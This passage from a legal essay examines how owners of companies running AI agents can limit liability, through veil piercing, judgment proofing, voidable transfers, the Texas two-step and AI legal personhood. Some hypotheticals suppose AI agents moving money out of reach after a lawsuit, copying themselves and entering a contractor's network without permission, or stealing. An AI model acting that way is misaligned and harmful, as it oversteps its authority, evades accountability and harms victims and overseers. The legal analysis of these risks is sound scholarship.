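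The court in *Minton* required active participation as well as thin capital, and Seminole had almost no capital at all. The case therefore doesn't prove that thin capital is enough in California, although lawyers sometimes cite it for that. Macey and Mitts argue that the real problem was poor oversight, because California law required at least three directors. Their reading seems strained, because the court cited that rule when explaining why Cavaney could not escape a director's duties and never said that the board was too small.

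### Insurance can count as capital

An owner can also defend against a claim of undercapitalization by buying insurance. In *Radaszewski v. Telecom Corporation* (1992), the Eighth Circuit applied Missouri law to a case in which a driver for the trucking company Contrux had seriously injured a motorcyclist. Contrux's parent, Telecom, had financed it mostly with loans, and the court assumed that Contrux was undercapitalized in the accounting sense. But Contrux had $11 million of liability insurance, more than federal rules required.

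Missouri courts treat a subsidiary's thin capital as a sign that the parent knowingly or recklessly created a business that could not pay its debts. The Eighth Circuit dismissed the claim against Telecom, deciding that a parent that arranges adequate insurance has not done this and that insurance may protect victims even better than a healthy balance sheet. By then, the insurer responsible for $10 million of the cover had failed. The court considered this at most a mistake in choosing an insurer, so the motorcyclist bore the risk of the insurer's failure.

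If the example company bought $95 million of cover, its owner would have a strong defense under *Radaszewski*, and the victims would be paid as long as the insurer stayed solvent. A policy that excluded harm caused by AI should not help an owner who knew about the exclusion, because the court's reasoning depended on what the parent knew when it bought the cover. If the company bought less cover, a court would have to decide how much was enough. Contrux could point to a federal minimum for truckers, but few rules set a minimum for companies that run AI agents.

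### How often owners pay

Thompson collected 1,583 US decisions from before 1986. Courts pierced the veil in 40 percent of them, and in half of the cases against companies with a single individual shareholder. They did so in 45 percent of cases under California law, 35 percent under New York law and none of the 11 under Delaware law, though the numbers are too small to prove that the states differ. No court in the sample pierced the veil of a publicly traded company. Shareholders in the largest AI developers are therefore unlikely to be held liable this way, although a listed company can still be liable as the owner of a subsidiary.

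The table shows how often courts pierced the veil when they mentioned particular facts.

| Fact mentioned by the court | Number of cases | Veil pierced |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 169 | 94% |
| Intertwined funds or activities | 63 | 86% |
| No real separation between owner and company | 141 | 85% |
| Too little capital | 120 | 73% |
| Ignored formalities | 151 | 67% |
| Same owners | 101 | 49% |
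| Same directors | 152 | 43% |

These percentages probably exaggerate how much each fact matters, because judges tend to mention the facts that support their decision. Thin capital appears in only 9 of the 70 tort cases in which courts pierced the veil.

Thompson found that courts pierced in 42 percent of contract cases but only 31 percent of tort cases. Scholars had expected the opposite, because accident victims are involuntary creditors. Part of the explanation is that owners often mislead people they do business with but rarely have contact with the strangers their companies injure. Yet when Thompson removed the cases involving misrepresentation, courts still pierced more often in contract cases, by 34 percent to 27. Most of the owners sued in tort cases were also companies themselves, which may have had more to lose and fought harder.

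Later studies disagree. Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) finds that courts pierced the corporate veil in just under half of 2,908 decisions. When Oh counted fraud separately, tort claims succeeded slightly more often than contract claims. Boyd and Hoffman's *Disputing Limited Liability* (2010) uses federal court dockets, which also record disputes that never produce a published opinion. According to Georgakopoulos's *Bankruptcy Veil-piercing*, it found that voluntary creditors were more likely to succeed. Differences in how researchers classify fraud explain some of the disagreement, but none of these studies shows the large advantage for involuntary creditors that economic theory would recommend.

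An injured stranger's chance of making the owner pay may also differ from the 31 percent success rate, because most veil-piercing disputes never reach a decision that researchers can count. Many victims never sue because they expect to lose, and owners with a weak defense often settle. Thompson gives the example of owners who settle because they believe that thin capital leads to piercing. Thin capital would then rarely appear in reported decisions, even if owners were paying because of it.

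Macey and Mitts classified 1,000 opinions by hand and another 8,380 with software that was about 77 percent accurate in tests. They argue that courts pierce the corporate veil to carry out the purpose of a statute, to remedy misrepresentation, or to treat creditors fairly when a company is insolvent. Phrases connected with these three reasons were two to four times as strongly associated with the outcome as phrases about thin capital. But a phrase like "hazardous waste" may show only what a case was about, and their measure does not distinguish phrases that predict piercing from phrases that predict a refusal. Their reading of the leading cases is better evidence, and they found no case in which a court pierced solely because a company had too little capital.

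The law has not changed much in victims' favor over time either. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) examined 30 years of decisions, partly to see whether the financial crisis had affected them, and found that courts were deciding cases much as they had before.

### Applying the test to the example company

Suppose the example company's owner put in $5 million, kept separate accounts and read the quarterly reports. The victims would probably fail in Delaware and New York, because they could prove only thin capital. In California they would have to show that $5 million was inadequate. That amount would cover two and a half years of the agent's expected harm, at $2 million a year, but only a twentieth of the harm from a $100 million accident. The court in *Minton* did not say which comparison to make. The victims would also have to prove that the owner actively participated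 in the business, and reading reports is weak evidence of that.

Now suppose the owner transferred the company's income to a personal account every Friday, paid a mortgage from the company's account and left only $200,000 for creditors. The victims would have a good case in all three states. They would not need to show that the owner knew anything was wrong with the agent.

A company's capital can also become inadequate without anyone moving money. For example, $5 million might be plenty for an agent that answers customers' questions, but far too little once the developer updates the underlying model and the company lets the agent make payments. The Eighth Circuit described undercapitalizing a company as putting it into business without enough money, so an owner could argue that the capital was adequate at the start. The victims' best answer would be that the owner approved the new use or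 took out profits after it began.

### One owner and fifty companies

An owner could limit losses further by running fifty copies of the example company, each with $5 million and the same agent. The New York Supreme Court's *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958) describes a family that split its taxis among 150 corporations, each holding two cabs worth $2,300 apiece.

Under enterprise liability, a court treats such sister companies as one business and lets victims claim against all of them. The New York Court of Appeals accepted this idea in *Walkovszky*, though it dismissed the claim against Carlton. If the ten corporations really operated as one business, they could all be liable for Walkovszky's injuries, but their shareholders still would not be.

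The fifty AI companies hold $250 million between them. If one causes $100 million of harm, enterprise liability could let its victims recover everything without touching the owner's personal money. If the owner had instead split the original $5 million into fifty parts of $100,000, enterprise liability would restore only that $5 million, leaving $95 million unpaid. If a shared software fault made all fifty companies' agents fail, and each caused $100 million of harm, the group's $250 million would cover only 5% of the $5 billion owed.

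Running the same software is unlikely to make fifty companies one business, since unrelated firms often buy the same product. The victims would need to show that the companies shared funds, staff, customers or computing accounts, or that one control system moved work between them. In Thompson's sample, courts pierced the corporate veil in 81 percent of cases that mentioned shared business activity, compared with 49 percent of those that mentioned shared owners. California courts have accepted a version of enterprise liability, but the Texas Supreme Court held in 2008 that operating as a single business is not enough without some abuse of the corporate form.

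If the companies are all bankrupt, a court can sometimes pool their assets and pay all their creditors from one fund. Macey and Mitts describe a case in which a court did this with a golf club and the tavern on its grounds, because the manager of both had decided check by check which business would pay each expense. But courts are reluctant to pool assets when lenders relied on the companies being separate. Each of the fifty AI companies might have its own lenders, who would object to sharing that company's $5 million with another company's victims.

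### Software that keeps perfect records

Software could prevent much of the careless management that victims normally use as evidence. It can record every decision, keep separate accounts for fifty companies and charge each one a market price for shared services. Human owners often neglect these tasks, which software can do at almost no cost. Ignored formalities matter less for LLCs, because under the uniform LLC act they are not a ground for making members or managers pay.

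Good records do not protect an owner who takes too much money out of the company. They may show that the company paid its owner a monthly license fee, that the fee absorbed all its profit, and that the owner chose the amount. Thompson's results suggest that courts care more about whether a company was really separate from its owner than about whether it had its own directors and office. Detailed records might therefore help victims, if a court orders the company to hand them over and the software has not deleted them.

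Control is harder to prove when software makes the daily decisions. The Missouri test in *Radaszewski* requires the owner to have completely dominated the company's policy and business practice in the transaction at issue, so that the company had no "separate mind, will or existence of its own". An owner who told the AI agent to make money and then left it alone could argue that nobody dominated the company when it emptied the bank accounts. Thompson found few cases against passive shareholders, and courts refused to pierce the corporate veil in five out of six of them.

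The victims could reply that the software has no will of its own in the legal sense and was carrying out the owner's instructions. Their argument would be stronger if the owner could change those instructions, set the agent's budget or withdraw money at any time. No court is known to have decided whether this kind of control amounts to domination. Courts have good reason to consider who controlled the agent's goals and money, because a rule based only on who made the daily decisions would reward owners for leaving a dangerous agent unsupervised.

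### When the company has no member

Victims of a memberless LLC have to find someone a court would treat as its owner. *Minton* helps them. Seminole never issued any shares, so Cavaney was never a shareholder, but the court still treated him as an "equitable owner", partly because he was due to receive a third of the shares.

In *Freeman v. Complex Computing* (1997), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that a software developer who owned no shares in a company, but controlled it and took most of its income, could count as its equitable owner. The lower court still had to decide whether he had used his control to commit a wrong. An AI founder who leaves an LLC but keeps the power to change its software, and collects its profits through a license, is in a similar position.

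A richer business that runs the company without owning it could also be liable. In *Mangan v. Terminal Transportation System*, which the New York Court of Appeals discussed in *Walkovszky*, the court made the defendant pay even though it held no shares in the company whose taxi caused the injury. The same people owned most of both businesses, and the defendant put its name on the taxis, repaired them and sent them out to customers. An AI firm would resemble Terminal if it branded and maintained agents in memberless companies and assigned them work. However, if nobody owned those companies, the common ownership that helped the plaintiff in *Mangan* would be missing.

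Courts may also hold managers liable for what a company owes. Macey and Mitts discuss *Mobridge Community Industries v. Toure*, in which South Dakota's highest court held four directors liable for a company's debt without saying that they owned shares. The directors had lied to a creditor about the company's finances, so the case is of limited use to a stranger who never relied on anything the directors said.

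It is harder to hold people liable when they only receive money from the company. Suppose the founder programs the company to send its spare cash to a daughter who knows nothing about the business. She benefits from the company but does not control it, so a court would have little reason to make her pay $95 million, though she might have to return some of what she received. A lawyer who only files the formation papers should also avoid liability. Justice Schauer wrote separately in *Minton* that ordinary legal work in setting up a company does not make a lawyer liable for its debts.

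If the founder has given up control and takes no income, a court probably won't pierce the corporate veil, and victims can then only argue that releasing the agent was careless. Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies would at least require an owner, though it would also shield that owner from liability.

### Does the threat make owners careful?

The best argument for relying on this remedy is that courts seem to use it sensibly, even when they explain it badly. In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz (2025) examined a sample of more than 300 decisions, from almost four years, in which judges pierced the veil. Gevurtz found that in about three-quarters of them, the judge could reasonably have concluded that the owner deceived creditors or siphoned off assets. Vague standards are also harder to plan around than fixed rules. An owner can meet a fixed minimum,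 as Carlton did with taxi insurance, but cannot be sure what a judge will regard as an injustice. Even a small risk may matter to someone who has $205 million and could lose half of it.

Gevurtz studied only cases in which courts pierced the veil, so the results don't cover victims whom courts turned away. Deception and siphoning have little to do with whether a company tested its AI agent. An owner can avoid both and still run a dangerous business with too little money. Thompson concluded that the law of veil piercing grew out of broken bargains and fits accidents poorly. He thought any change for tort victims would probably have to come from legislation or other legal doctrines.

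If the threat of having to pay is strong enough, the owner will want the company to take the earlier safety precaution, which costs $400,000 a year and halves a 2 percent chance of the accident. If the owner cares only about the average result and has a probability q of having to pay the missing $95 million, the owner expects an accident for which the company is liable to cost 5 + 95q million dollars. Under strict liability, this cost exceeds the earlier threshold of $40 million only if q is above about 37 percent. Under negligence, the threshold is $20 million, so q must be above about 16 percent.

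The 31 percent piercing rate that Thompson found in tort cases would be high enough to make the owner take the precaution under negligence, but not under strict liability. The true chance, q, is probably lower for an owner who keeps personal money and records separate from the company's, and better accounts can reduce it further. Under strict liability, a 31 percent chance of piercing costs the owner an expected $589,000 a year. Cutting that chance to 5 percent through better accounts would save about $494,000 a year, while the safety precaution alone would save about $345,000, so an owner choosing between the two would spend the money on accounting.

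## Recovering assets that were moved out before the claim

An owner who keeps perfect accounts can still leave the company with very little to pay victims. If the company paid out its profits every year, a court can sometimes reverse those payments. But an owner who plans ahead will keep valuable assets out of the company from the start, which leaves no transfer for a court to reverse.

### Separating the assets from the agent

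Suppose the example company's owner divides the business among four companies. One owns the AI model's weights and licenses them by the month. Another holds the contract for computing power and resells it within the group. A sales company signs up customers and collects their fees. The operating company runs the agent, and the sales company pays it just enough each month to cover its bills. The weights company has also lent working cash to the operating company, secured on everything the operating company owns.

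The business as a whole is worth as much as before, but the operating company might now hold $50,000 instead of $5 million. If its AI agent empties strangers' bank accounts, the victims will find that the company rents its model and computers, and that the weights company has first claim on its cash.

*The Death of Liability* (LoPucki, 1996) described structures like this long before AI agents existed. LoPucki predicted an economy divided into "entities that own things and entities that do things". In his main example, Exxon sells all its assets to separate companies, which fund the purchase by selling securities to investors. Exxon then rents the assets back and pays the proceeds of the sale to its shareholders. It produces oil as before, but it no longer owns anything that someone injured in a spill could seize.

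LoPucki thought courts would probably not undo this arrangement. Buyers who paid a fair price could keep the assets. Victims could try to recover the dividends, but they might have to sue tens of thousands of shareholders, and after about four years it would be too late to sue. Exxon could avoid even that risk by forming a new company that owned nothing and rented everything, because the new company would have made no transfers.

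He thought only expense and reputation had stopped large companies from doing this. Computers were making the necessary records cheaper to keep, and he expected competition to push companies to copy whichever went first.

### Why large companies did not follow

In *Corporate judgment proofing*, White called this story "fictional" and tested it against the accounts of US public companies. The number of companies with significant secured debt was falling, and the typical company consistently held about $1.75 in assets for every dollar it owed. Companies also carried about as much liability insurance in 1995 as in 1981.

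LoPucki's own figures showed that unsecured creditors received something in 20 percent of bankruptcy liquidations in 1976, but in only 5 percent by 1991–92. These figures are compatible with White's findings, because White studied listed companies and most bankrupt businesses are small. White's data also combined each parent with its subsidiaries, so they could not show whether a group had put its risks in one company and its assets in another. He checked 22 companies in risky industries and found no clear trend toward more subsidiaries, but the sample was small.

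Schwarcz, in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, found a weakness in the Exxon example. A company that sells an asset to a stranger at a fair price has the cash instead, so victims lose nothing until the company pays the cash out. The sale can also create a large tax bill. When Schwarcz wrote, the federal rate was up to 35 percent of the gain. He accepted that related companies have more reason to make such deals, because one owner keeps the benefit, but thought existing law dealt with those deals adequately. Mooney, in *Judgment proofing, bankruptcy policy, and the dark side of tort liability*, agreed.

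White and Schwarcz were right about large public companies, which still pay enormous claims. Their arguments are weaker for a new AI business. A founder who puts the weights in a separate company on the first day has no gain to pay tax on, no shareholders to persuade and little reputation to lose. White also dismissed private companies as a modest problem because few could cause enough harm to matter, but that assumption fails for a small company whose agent can cause $100 million of harm.

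### Which transfers a court can undo

Since a statute of 1571, English law has let creditors undo transfers meant to cheat them. The current US model law is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act* (2014), and most states have adopted it or an earlier version. Any creditor can use the act, including an injured person who has not yet won a judgment. The creditor has to show only that each part of the claim is more likely true than not.

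One way to recover the assets is to prove that the company transferred them intending to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. The company need not have had particular victims in mind, so people it injures after the transfer can also sue. Owners rarely admit this intent, so courts infer it from the circumstances. Typical signs are that the money went to an insider, the company hid the transfer, it gave away nearly everything it had, or somebody had just threatened to sue it.

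Victims can also win without proving intent if the company received too little in return for the transfer and was in poor financial shape. Insolvency is the easiest condition to prove, whether the company was already insolvent or the transfer made it so, but only people who already had a claim at the time can rely on it. Someone injured later must show that the transfer left the company with unreasonably small assets for its business, or that the company should have expected debts it could not pay.

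A dividend fails the fair-value test because the owner gives the company nothing for it. License fees are harder to challenge. If the operating company paid $4 million for a license worth $1 million, and the weights company had acted in good faith, victims could recover at most $3 million. They would also have to prove what the license was worth, which is difficult if nobody outside the group has bought one. A genuine secured loan is usually hard to challenge, because the company received the money it borrowed.

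The court can order repayment by whoever first received the asset or benefited from the transfer. It can also order later recipients to repay, except those who paid for the asset in good faith and people who acquired it from them in good faith.

Most states follow the time limits in the Iowa Legislature's *Extinguishment of claim for relief*. Victims have four years from the transfer to sue. If they can prove intent, they have four years from the transfer or one year from when they could reasonably have discovered it, whichever is later. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act* (1998) instead applies the state's general limitation periods, usually six years.

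Company law separately limits what a company may pay its owners. A Delaware LLC may not make a distribution that leaves it owing more than its assets are worth. An owner, called a member, who received a payment knowing it broke this rule must return it if sued within three years. But the member owes the money to the company, and Delaware's Supreme Court held in *CML V v. Bax* (2011) that an insolvent LLC's creditors cannot sue on its behalf. Victims therefore generally need a bankruptcy trustee, the person who collects a bankrupt company's assets, to bring this claim for them.

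### Five years of payouts

Suppose the example company starts with $5 million and earns $4 million a year, which it pays to its owner every March. In December of year four, its agent causes the $100 million harm. The company makes its usual payment the following March, and in October of year five the victims sue the company for damages and the owner for the return of the payouts. Under the four-year limit, the victims' position is as follows.

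| Payout | Amount | What victims must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | $4 million | That the company intended to cheat creditors, and that they could not have discovered the payout more than a year before suing | Usually lost |
| Years two to four | $12 million | Intent, or that the company kept too little for its business or should have expected debts it could not pay | Uncertain |
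| Year five | $4 million | That the company was insolvent and received nothing in return | Recoverable |

The company still has its original $5 million. With the year-five payout, the victims collect $9 million, or nine cents for each dollar they lost. If they also win the dispute over years two to four, they collect $21 million.

The outcome of that dispute would depend on whether $5 million was unreasonably little for a business that ran this agent. As in a veil-piercing case, the owner would compare that sum with the agent's expected harm, and the victims would compare it with the harm the accident caused. Courts have mostly applied this test to companies that ran short of money for ordinary bills, so it is uncertain how much weight they would give a 2 percent risk of disaster.

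Victims who wait for a damages judgment before pursuing the payouts can run out of time to recover some of them. If they sued to recover the payouts in October of year seven, those from years two and three would normally be out of time as well, and the most they could collect would fall from $21 million to $13 million. Bankruptcy can help, because a trustee usually has two years after the bankruptcy filing to pursue any transfer that creditors could still have challenged on the filing date. If the company owed federal taxes, some courts would also let the trustee use the tax authority's longer time limit, which might make the first payout recoverable again.

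Even if the owner returned every payout, the victims would have only $25 million. Voidable transfer law restores what the company once had, so reaching the owner's other $200 million still requires veil piercing or proof that the owner was personally at fault.

### When the business moves or closes

The owner might instead sell the business to a new company and leave the claims with the old one. A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on the seller's debts. Under the doctrine of successor liability, victims can sue the buyer if it agreed to take on the debts, if the sale was really a merger or a fraud, or if the buyer is the old company under a new name. The deadline for suing the buyer is the same as for the original injury.

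Victims usually need to prove that the buyer and the old company have the same owners to show that the buyer is the old company under a new name. Two memberless companies running the same agent have no owners to compare. California's courts allow another kind of claim, which most states have rejected. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), the state's Supreme Court let an injured man sue a company that had bought a ladder maker and continued its product line, because the sale had left him with no effective claim against the original maker. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that bought an AI agent and kept serving its customers. A bankruptcy court can block such claims by approving a sale free of them, and Character Technologies has asked its court to approve such a sale.

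An owner who dissolves the company must first provide for its creditors. A Delaware LLC has to set aside enough for claims it knows about and for unknown claims that are likely to emerge within ten years, based on the facts it has. Suppose the company knew that its agent had installed faulty code on customers' machines, but paid all its money to the owner and closed. The owner would have to return the payment if they knew it broke the rule, but again only if someone sued within three years. Harm that appeared in year six could therefore fall within the ten years the company had to plan for, but after the owner's liability had ended.

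### Johnson & Johnson and the Texas two-step

A Texas company can divide itself in two and choose which of the new companies takes each asset and each debt. In a Texas two-step, a business puts its lawsuits into one company, keeps its valuable operations in the other, and has the first file for bankruptcy. The filing halts the lawsuits against that company. The business then asks the court for a settlement that also protects the rest of the group.

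In 2021, tens of thousands of people were suing Johnson & Johnson, claiming that its talc powder had caused cancer. Johnson & Johnson moved these liabilities into a new company, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy. Because the claims already existed, leaving LTL empty would have invited a challenge under voidable transfer law, so Johnson & Johnson gave it a right to about $61.5 billion in funding. In 2023, a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because a company with access to that much money was not in financial distress. LTL filed again within hours, with a smaller funding agreement, and another judge dismissed that case for the same reason.

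The Texas Lawbook describes a third attempt in 2024 through a new company, Red River Talc, which offered about $9 billion to an estimated 90,000 women. In March 2025, Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan and dismissed the case. The American Bankruptcy Institute quotes his criticism of the short voting period for thousands of claimants, "all done to get to 75% at any cost".

Judge Lopez also relied on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the decade after 2007, as lawsuits mounted. They offered to return up to $6 billion if the court ended all opioid claims against them. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law does not let a court do this without the claimants' consent. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red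 River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) explains that Judge Lopez refused to make an exception for a plan that promised to pay claims in full.

Owners can still settle part of their liability through a company's bankruptcy. The trustee controls the claim to recover payouts and can settle it for all creditors. The owner of the example company might therefore return $10 million and end the dispute over the $4 million payments. But victims who did not consent could still sue the owner for personal negligence, such as switching off the agent's spending limits. In November 2025, a judge approved a new Purdue plan worth about $7.4 billion, under which only people who agree give up their claims against the family.

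Johnson & Johnson went back to fighting the talc claims in ordinary courts and, according to MT Newswires' *Johnson & Johnson Faces Setback as Bankruptcy Court Denies Talc Settlement Plan* (2025), reversed about $7 billion it had set aside for them. ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (2026) reports the company has since offered $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer claims, provided at least 95 percent of claimants take part.

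That is less than Red River offered, but corporate structure does not explain the difference. A week before the announcement, a judge had told the plaintiffs to show why their cases should continue, given that their witnesses could not directly link the powder to their cancers. The failure of the bankruptcy plan may also hurt people who fall ill later. Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) reports that their court-appointed representative asked Judge Lopez to reconsider for that reason, and that he refused.

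The two-step failed for Johnson & Johnson because it was solvent and its claimants already existed. Other courts have been more tolerant. The paper company Georgia-Pacific created Bestwall to hold its asbestos claims. Bestwall filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017 and was still in bankruptcy eight years later, with lawsuits over those claims on hold. An AI business that separates its agent from its assets before anyone is hurt has an easier task than Johnson & Johnson or Georgia-Pacific, because it has no existing claimants who could object and does not need to provide $61.5 billion.

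### When an agent controls the money

Recovering a transfer takes months or years, while an AI agent with access to a company's accounts can empty them within seconds of reading a legal complaint. Victims can ask a court to freeze the money before trial, but the Uniform Law Commission notes that the Supreme Court has restricted such orders. A judge normally has to notify the company and hold a hearing first, which gives the agent time to act. Victims can get an emergency order without notice if they have evidence that the money is about to disappear, but people outside the company will rarely have that evidence.

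A court would also have to decide whose intention counts if an AI agent moved the money and no human knew. No court is known to have ruled on this. A court could still consider the usual signs of intent, such as a transfer to an affiliate just after a lawsuit, and the agent's records might show its reasons. Victims who were already creditors at the time could avoid the question by proving that the company was insolvent and received too little in return.

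Some of an AI company's assets are worth much less to victims than to the company. Suppose it spends $3 million of its $5 million on cloud credits, which are prepayments for computing power. Providers' terms often forbid customers to resell credits or exchange them for cash, so a creditor who seized them might get nothing. The provider could keep the $3 million, because it sold the credits in good faith at the normal price. If the company instead gives an affiliate a copy of its model weights, it still has the original, so the affiliate could argue that the company lost nothing. Victims would have to show that the original became less valuable once somebody else could use the model.

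Cryptocurrency is often easier to trace than cash, because most blockchains publish every transaction. The issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can also freeze them at a court's request. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this, so victims need either the private keys or a person the court can threaten with jail for withholding them, and a memberless company may have no such person.

Moving the money abroad adds another lawsuit. LoPucki describes trusts in the Cook Islands, where the law lets people shelter their own money from creditors. The Cook Islands do not enforce American judgments, so victims must start again in the local courts. It can also be unclear which law applies. The uniform act uses the law of the place where the company does business or has its chief executive office, but a company that consists of an agent on rented servers in three countries may have no obvious place of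 business and no chief executive.

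## Deciding whether an AI should be a legal person

A lawmaker could make an AI a legal person, so that victims could sue the AI itself and not only the company or the people behind it. No legal system has yet done this. The example company's victims are $95 million short, so the change would help them only if it added money to pay their claims and left everyone else's liability in place. An AI starts with no assets. If the founder put the company's $5 million in the AI's name, the victims would sue a different defendant and collect the same five cents on the dollar.

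### Europe's "electronic persons"

The best-known proposal comes from a non-binding resolution of the European Parliament (2017), which asked the European Commission to draft rules on liability for robots. Parliament listed several options, starting with compulsory insurance. One was that the most sophisticated robots might, in the long run, become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament also proposed a register where anyone dealing with a robot could look up the fund behind it, who had paid in, and any limit on its liability for property damage.

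Parliament was less clear about who would pay. Except in cases of property damage, it did not want victims' compensation limited merely because a machine had harmed them, and it accepted that for the time being a human had to be responsible. But it also asked the Commission to consider limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. Suppose four firms each put $2.5 million into such a fund and owed nothing more. Victims of a $100 million accident would have a judgment for the full amount but could collect only $10 million, even if one of the firms was worth billions.

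In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter urging the European Commission to drop the idea of making robots legal persons. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. A robot with the legal status of a human would acquire human rights, they said, and companies and trusts need people to direct or manage them. Their argument about companies is weaker in the United States, where a memberless LLC may already let software run a company with no human in it.

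Two groups of experts advising the Commission also rejected personhood in 2019. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that one, which worked on general AI policy, recommended leaving liability with existing people and companies. The other, which worked on liability, objected that an electronic person would need its own funds to pay claims, and that those funds would in practice cap what victims could recover. Victims would then try to reach the people or companies behind the electronic person, as they now try to pierce the corporate veil. In 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

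### A shield for the people behind the machine

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made a broader case against electronic persons in 2017. They accept that the law could make a robot a legal person, because personhood is a fiction that legal systems use for their own purposes. But they worry that people would exploit this status. Someone could give a risky job to a robot, and anyone the robot hurt would have a claim against the robot alone.

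One warning comes from the International Tin Council, an organization that governments used to control the price of tin. It borrowed heavily and could not pay its debts when the price collapsed in 1985. The creditors sued the member governments, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that made the members liable. Even with ordinary companies, courts are inconsistent about when to pierce the corporate veil and hold the owners liable. A new kind of legal person would have no case law, and a judge might decide that the legislature had left victims no way to reach the people behind it.

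Veil piercing also requires a person behind the entity who can be held liable, and a robot might have nobody directing it after its release. A lawmaker could make the manufacturer give the robot money, but the robot could spend it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant point out that the law has other ways of dealing with a human wrongdoer who has no money, from an apology to jail, but that these would achieve little against a machine.

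These are good reasons not to simply declare AIs legal persons and leave the courts to work out the details, but they do not prove that personhood must protect the humans involved. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant stress that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, which a legislature can assign separately. The law professor Nadia Batenka takes the same view, according to *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) describes proposals to give limited legal standing to AI, particularly to high-risk or highly autonomous systems. Such a statute could let victims sue an AI and seize its property without changing what anyone else owes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* quotes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who thinks it would be hard to justify excusing people from blame simply because they relied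 on an AI. A legislature that agreed could include that principle in the statute.

In *Robot, Inc* (2019), Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, considers how AI unsettles the division of responsibility between the firms that make a device and the people who use it. His earlier *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) explains why he regards personhood as a cap on liability. Even if manufacturers had to insure every robot, they would owe nothing above the policy limit. Wagner does not rule out a cap, but he wants lawmakers to debate it openly instead of hiding it in the idea of an electronic person.

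A cap would also make a rich manufacturer less careful. Suppose the law requires $20 million of insurance for an agent that could cause $100 million of harm, and the manufacturer owes nothing more. The $400,000 precaution from the earlier example cuts the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the insurer has to pay whenever the agent causes the accident, the precaution saves the insurer an expected $200,000 a year. Even if the insurer passes on the whole saving through a lower premium, the manufacturer will not buy the precaution, just as it would not if it owned only $20 million.

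Wagner makes one exception, for robots that users put together from separately sold hardware and software or whose safety features they tamper with. In these cases, he argues, it would be unfair to make victims work out which part failed. An electronic person would give them one defendant to sue, and its insurer would then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This exception may matter more now than when Wagner wrote, because people often assemble AI agents from one company's model, another company's tools and add-ons by strangers. But the arrangement makes those companies careful only if the insurer can still sue them, and it pays victims in full only if the policy is large enough.

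### A company that humans own and AIs run

*How to Count AIs* makes the most developed case for giving AIs a legal form. It begins with an imaginary homeowner who lets an AI assistant improve their internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in AIs from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, the others insist that they followed instructions, and nobody can tell which of them made the decision.

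Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's actions to a human whom a court could hold liable. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, meaning a group of programs that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty affects whichever agent made the decision. They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame and hand her money to Betty before a court can seize it. Copies of an AI might behave in either way.

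The proposed A-corp addresses thin identity through a public register that names each company's human owners. The AI that manages an A-corp holds a secret digital key and can issue more limited credentials to other programs, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Banks and suppliers check these credentials against the register before they deal with a program. Whatever a program does with a valid credential counts as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp cannot escape liability by claiming the program exceeded its authority.

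An AI that sets out to steal will not use its own key to do it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib therefore want the law eventually to require every AI agent that acts in public to have an A-corp, and to require businesses to check that it does. They suggest joint liability as one possible penalty for a business that deals with an agent without verifying it. This could be the most valuable part of the plan for victims. If a bank let an unregistered agent empty their accounts, they could claim against the bank, which is much more likely than the agent's owner to have $100 million.

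Arbel, Goldstein and Salib rely on incentives to establish thick identity. Whatever an AI's goal is, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. The managing AI therefore has a reason to share control only with programs whose goals match its own, and to watch the others closely. A-corps whose managing AIs choose badly run out of money and close. They expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents that try to avoid paying damages, even if none of the AIs inside them has obeying the law as a goal.

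They do not think suing humans will be enough. People use agents to avoid supervising every step, so often no human could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. When a Walmart employee commits a violent crime, the law can punish the employee whether or not the company was also at fault. If the wrongdoer is an AI with no legal identity, the law can act only against the humans around it.

Their plan has looser capital requirements. They would keep limited liability as the default, partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and they propose no specific minimum of assets. If an owner puts in too little, they want courts to pierce the corporate veil aggressively. They expect cautious businesses to avoid A-corps that could not pay for a mistake, but accept that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no such choice. They are open to unlimited liability if experience shows that owners should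 pay more.

The default would do little for the example company's victims, because an owner who put $5 million into an A-corp and kept proper accounts would probably lose only that. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that making the owner pay more would not deter harm the owner could not have prevented. But an owner who cannot control an agent can still decide not to run it. An owner who was liable for all the harm, and able to pay, would shut down the earlier agent that earned $1 million a year but caused $2 million of expected harm.

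### Does the AI have enough to lose?

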